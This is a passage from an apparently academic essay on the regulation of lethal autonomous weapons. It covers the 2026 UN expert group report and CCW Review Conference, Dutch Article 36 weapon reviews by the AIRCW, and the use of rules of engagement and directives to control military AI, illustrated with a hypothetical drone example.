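The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it a few days later to the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference, and his summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting. The report describes the weapons, states that IHL applies to them, and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. It also includes measures on responsibility and accountability.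 Its measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result" after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the agreement and called it an important step that the Netherlands had helped to shape. The document is not binding, but according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), diplomats and arms control experts considered it the most substantial progress in more than a decade of talks. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the final report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but was a sufficient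 basis for negotiating a treaty.

Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Comments on earlier drafts may therefore not apply to the final text. In August the ICRC (2026) had welcomed a draft that prohibited using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. Such a rule would help to answer the objection about planning, because planners can hardly control an attack whose effects they can't foresee.

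States also disagree about what they have accepted. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The Netherlands has never asked for constant control either, and the wider loop is meant to allow attacks that nobody supervises to the end. A state that wants few limits can therefore adopt the Dutch idea without the conditions that the Dutch government attached to it in 2019.

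Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that human control is important for complying with it, and that there are no convincing arguments for further restrictions. The Dutch foreign minister took a similar position in parliament in 2019, but the Netherlands says which weapons it considers illegal for lack of control, while Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

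### The Review Conference

The Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, had to make the next decision. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement that year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The Netherlands did not join the proposal, but its ambassador had just spent three years as chair, so its absence is weak evidence of what it wanted.

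The proposal failed. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. According to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026), about 100 states had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and all 128 parties had to consent to the decision. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

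Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians in danger. Austria had warned in September that another mandate just to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disagreements. The new mandate goes a little further by giving states a date and an accord to work on, but it doesn't commit them to a treaty.

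The result also shows a problem with the conditions the Dutch government set in 2022. It wanted the states that develop these weapons to take part in a ban, and Russia and the United States are already members of the CCW. But because the CCW works by consensus, either of them can block a ban. States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997, but Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty.

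## Legal review before use and military orders during use

A treaty on autonomous weapons is years away, if it comes at all. Until then, a state that wants to keep these weapons within the law depends mostly on its own procedures. Its lawyers can review a weapon before the armed forces get it, and its commanders can give orders about when and how to use it. Zwanenburg has written a few sentences about these reviews and co-written a policy brief about these orders.

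### What the review asks

The duty under Article 36 begins when a state is studying or developing a weapon, so the review should start while engineers can still change the design.

The reviewers check whether IHL bans the weapon outright. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (Belhaj, 2021), a Dutch member of parliament's proposal on autonomous weapons, lists three banned categories: weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, such as lasers that blind permanently; weapons that cannot be aimed only at military targets, such as some mines; and weapons with uncontrollable effects, such as a computer virus that disables the emergency services' communications along with the army's. An autonomous weapon could carry a blinding laser, for example, so reviewers have to look at each weapon separately.

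Most weapons pass that test. It is harder to work out when a lawful weapon would become unlawful. For example, reviewers might approve a Harpy for use against radars along a front line but not near a port where civilian ships use similar radars.

The treaty leaves the procedure to each state, and the Netherlands wants to keep it that way. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), its reply to the second AIV and CAVV report, the Dutch government said it urges other states to set up reviews and share the results where possible. But it opposed requiring them to publish everything, because of state security and commercial confidentiality, and wanted each state to decide whether to put the duty into national law.

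### The Dutch committee

In the Netherlands, a Ministry of Defence committee called the AIRCW is responsible for these reviews. A working group does the review, the committee advises the minister of defence, and the minister decides whether the armed forces may use the weapon. According to the 2022 letter, the committee publishes its advice online, taking into account commercial secrets and operational details. The government also promised to explore giving the committee a statutory basis.

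The AIV and CAVV suggested that the AIRCW also coordinate talks between the government, companies and research institutes. The government refused because this would blur the committee's legal task. That seems right, since a committee that has helped a company develop a weapon is badly placed to reject it. But the minister who receives the advice also buys the weapons, and outsiders can't check what the committee leaves out.

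Zwanenburg first commented on these reviews in the 2005 paper, where he and his colleagues wrote that there will be "a strong disincentive to acquire" a weapon if a review finds that using it would violate international law. They made the point just after describing the armed forces as an important potential market for agents, so it is partly a warning to developers that a system that ignores IHL may be hard to sell, at least to buyers that take reviews seriously.

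His other texts on the reviews are yearbook entries on government policy. The 2013 edition of *The Netherlands* records that the defence minister offered to share the AIRCW's experience with other states. The 2016 edition links these reviews to the government's wish for human control from the design stage. It also reports that the AIRCW would assess weapons with autonomous functions, and that the government would say so explicitly whenever it bought one. Zwanenburg's publication list at the University of Amsterdam includes no separate study of Article 36 and autonomy.

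In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, foreign minister Koenders and defence minister Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) agreed with the AIV and CAVV that strict reviews are important. The advisers wanted the AIRCW to use meaningful human control as its guide, and extensive tests in a realistic environment before any purchase. The ministers replied that such testing was already standing policy.

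Human control is hard to use as a test at this stage because, in the Dutch view, people exercise much of that control when they plan an attack, and the AIRCW reviews a weapon before anyone has planned one. It can check whether the weapon gives its operators the information they need and lets them limit the area and duration of an attack, but it has to assume that they will use those features well.

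### Why one review may not be enough

A lawyer who approves a rifle can expect it to work the same way next year, but that is much less certain for a weapon that uses AI. A drone trained to recognise tanks in summer may do worse in snow, and nobody can test it in every combination of weather, terrain and camouflage. Engineers often can't explain a particular mistake, so they can't say when it will happen again. Because they keep retraining the software, the lawyer's approval may soon be out of date.

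Belhaj wrote that states sometimes review autonomous weapons late or not at all, because much of the technology also has civilian uses and a military use isn't always obvious at first.

Governments are still working out how to deal with this. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Australian Defence Force brought together experts from eight states in Sydney in April 2024 to discuss these reviews, a year after a first meeting on the subject.

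One answer is to approve a weapon only for the conditions in which the armed forces have tested it. These could include the type of target, the area, the duration and the surroundings, which the Dutch government's 2022 letter discusses as limits on use, not as part of a review. The letter contrasts defence against an incoming missile on the open sea with chaotic fighting in a densely populated area. Good test results in the first setting would give reviewers very little evidence of how the weapon would perform in the second.

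Reviewers can also test their reasoning on common scenarios, such as those in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published for the UN's disarmament research institute. But lawyers may not be able to tell whether a test result will hold elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that regulation must be based on how AI models actually behave, and that AI researchers should be involved throughout. For the AIRCW, that would mean giving engineers a large role in the review.

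Another answer is to keep assessing the weapon after armed forces start using it. Kwik, the lead author of the 2025 policy brief, calls this "iterative assessment". According to the Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’*, armed forces would collect information on how a system performs in real operations, look for unidentified risks, and change their procedures. The legal basis is their duty to prevent the same harm from happening again once they know about the risk, even though the first failure may be unavoidable.

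This is realistic about what testing can achieve, although it means some people will be harmed before the army learns of a risk. It also depends on good records. Belhaj proposed that all autonomous weapons the Netherlands develops or buys should be able to carry a device that records data and sends it to a database.

Neither answer settles which changes require a new legal review. Engineers at the front could hardly fix anything if every software update required one, but the original approval would soon mean little if none did. A sensible compromise would be to require a new review whenever an update changes what the weapon can attack or where it can operate, and routine retesting for other updates.

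### The workshop and the policy brief

Conditions set in a legal review protect people only if the operator knows about them, so someone has to turn them into orders. Zwanenburg convened the November 2024 workshop on this subject with Kwik and Bérénice Boutin, another researcher at the Asser Institute.

The Asser Institute's plan for the workshop, *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024), explains why rules of engagement looked promising. Many commanders and operators lack the background to understand an AI system's weaknesses, so a short instruction may help them more than a long technical document. The rules also let senior authorities forbid using a system in particular situations. They might do so because it is untested there and could strike indiscriminately, because operators under pressure would accept whatever it recommends, or because relying on it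 too much would turn the public against the operation.

The organisers invited fifteen experts, who attended seminars and then worked on a fictional use case. Their task was to draft rules for it together. The Asser Institute pointed out that military commanders usually write such rules themselves.

*Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 policy brief from the Asser Institute, discusses whether traditional "numbered" rules of engagement are a good way to give instructions about AI. These rules come from catalogues of sample rules arranged in numbered series, such as NATO's MC 362/1 and the *San Remo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*. Drafters pick the rules they need and fill in blanks for the mission. The brief also discusses how the authorities who issue orders can translate technical details into instructions that the armed forces can follow.

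The experts agreed that rules of engagement remain fundamental, but that AI is so complex and unpredictable that it may need more flexible directives, written for the context in which a unit will use the system. The brief advises drafters to write the AI instructions into whichever existing military instruments suit them best. It also recommends ways to approach, analyse and formalise such directives. In its summary of the findings, the Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025) emphasises thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators.

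### What such orders might look like

A numbered rule may not be enough. Suppose, to use a different example from the one in the workshop, that an army has a drone that circles over an area and attacks mobile missile launchers, which it recognises with a camera. The engineers trained it mostly on pictures taken in deserts, and the army now wants to use it in farming country during the harvest.

The staff begin with a risk assessment, comparing the conditions in which the army tested the drone with those of the mission. They find that nobody has tested it around combine harvesters or grain lorries with raised beds, which can look like launchers from above.

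A numbered rule could authorise the unit to use the drone against missile launchers in a named area, but that rule would not cover the harvest.

A separate directive for the harvest could allow the drone to attack by itself only in a forested zone without farms, and for no more than thirty minutes after a reconnaissance flight. Elsewhere, an operator would have to confirm each target. The unit would have to report every false identification the same day, and could not fly a drone with new software until someone had checked whether the legal review still covered it. Only the brigade commander could relax these limits.

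Finally, the operators need training, because the order to confirm each target is useless if they don't know what a grain lorry looks like on the screen.

### Rules for the soldier or rules for the weapon

Hans Boddens Hosang, one of Zwanenburg's co-authors in 2005, had already argued in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that the classic system of rules of engagement could cope with autonomous weapons. But he thought it might eventually need some adjustment, from rules aimed at the operator to rules for specific weapons. He wrote in a personal capacity while deputy director of legal affairs at the Ministry of Defence.

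Armed forces already have similar directives. Boddens Hosang gives the example of one that forbids long-range artillery to fire unless an observer can see the target. A commander may order this to reduce civilian harm beyond what IHL requires. The order to confirm each target in the drone example works in the same way. Boddens Hosang also says, about cyber operations, that a rule covering computers or software in general would be meaningless. A rule covering "AI" in general would probably be almost as meaningless.

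Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, has more confidence in rules of engagement. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that they suit AI because they combine political, military and legal considerations and because commanders can adapt them during a mission. They could specify where operators may use a system, for how long, for which tasks and under what form of human control. They could also specify when an operator must inform a superior of something unexpected, when a commander must ask for legal advice, and when an algorithm that has developed new features needs another legal review.

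Vestner and the policy brief both call for specific instructions that commanders can change, and they differ mainly about where to write them down. They seem to disagree about whether rules of engagement are enough, but the doubts in the brief concern numbered rules in particular, while Vestner also counts operational plans and standing directives as forms of rules of engagement.

Vestner notes that armed forces generally don't distribute the full rules to all ranks, and often give soldiers a memory card with a simplified version. If the limit on new software is in an annex that only the headquarters has, the sergeant who launches the drone won't know about it.

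### What orders cannot do

An order can change how people use a system but can't fix a fault in it. If the drone mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher for a reason nobody foresaw, the directive won't cover that mistake. The commander can keep the drone away from towns or stop using it, which limits the harm but also gives up part of what the army bought it for. Engineers have to fix the fault itself, and if they can't, the reviewers should be willing to withdraw their approval. The workshop's organisers were aware of this problem, since they asked the experts to identify risks that rules of engagement can't reduce.

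Orders also do little good when commanders lack the time to follow them. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on AI targeting recommendations that they are responsible for but "neither built nor reviewed" and cannot fully audit. According to the article, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but doesn't yet define an operational standard. Deciding beforehand which recommendations the system may make, and where, would be more useful than telling such commanders to verify every one.

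### Legal advisers and data from allies

The time limit also affects the legal advisers whom Additional Protocol I requires states to make available to military commanders. In 2022 Zwanenburg published an article on their role in targeting from a Dutch perspective. Nobody can consult a lawyer about each target in ninety seconds, so with a fast system advisers have to do most of their work earlier, when the staff plan the operation and draft the orders. To do it well, they need to know the conditions under which the AIRCW approved the weapon.

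Those conditions may depend on data from other countries. In 2025, Zwanenburg spoke about sharing such data at a West Point workshop on AI in multinational operations. A country like the Netherlands may not have enough of its own images of an enemy's equipment to train or test a system. If an ally provides them, Dutch reviewers need to know where the images came from and what they leave out, but the ally may want to keep that secret.

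The Netherlands would also have to consider what an ally does with Dutch data. Zwanenburg and van Amstel's report on 2016 includes a related answer from the defence minister about intelligence that partners might use for drone attacks. The minister said the government has to reassess whether to keep sharing intelligence if it knows that a partner uses it, or will use it, to violate IHL. The same principle could apply to training data, but it would be harder to follow. Investigators can sometimes trace an air strike to a tip about a particular house, but they would struggle to show that a few thousand Dutch photographs caused a model's mistake.
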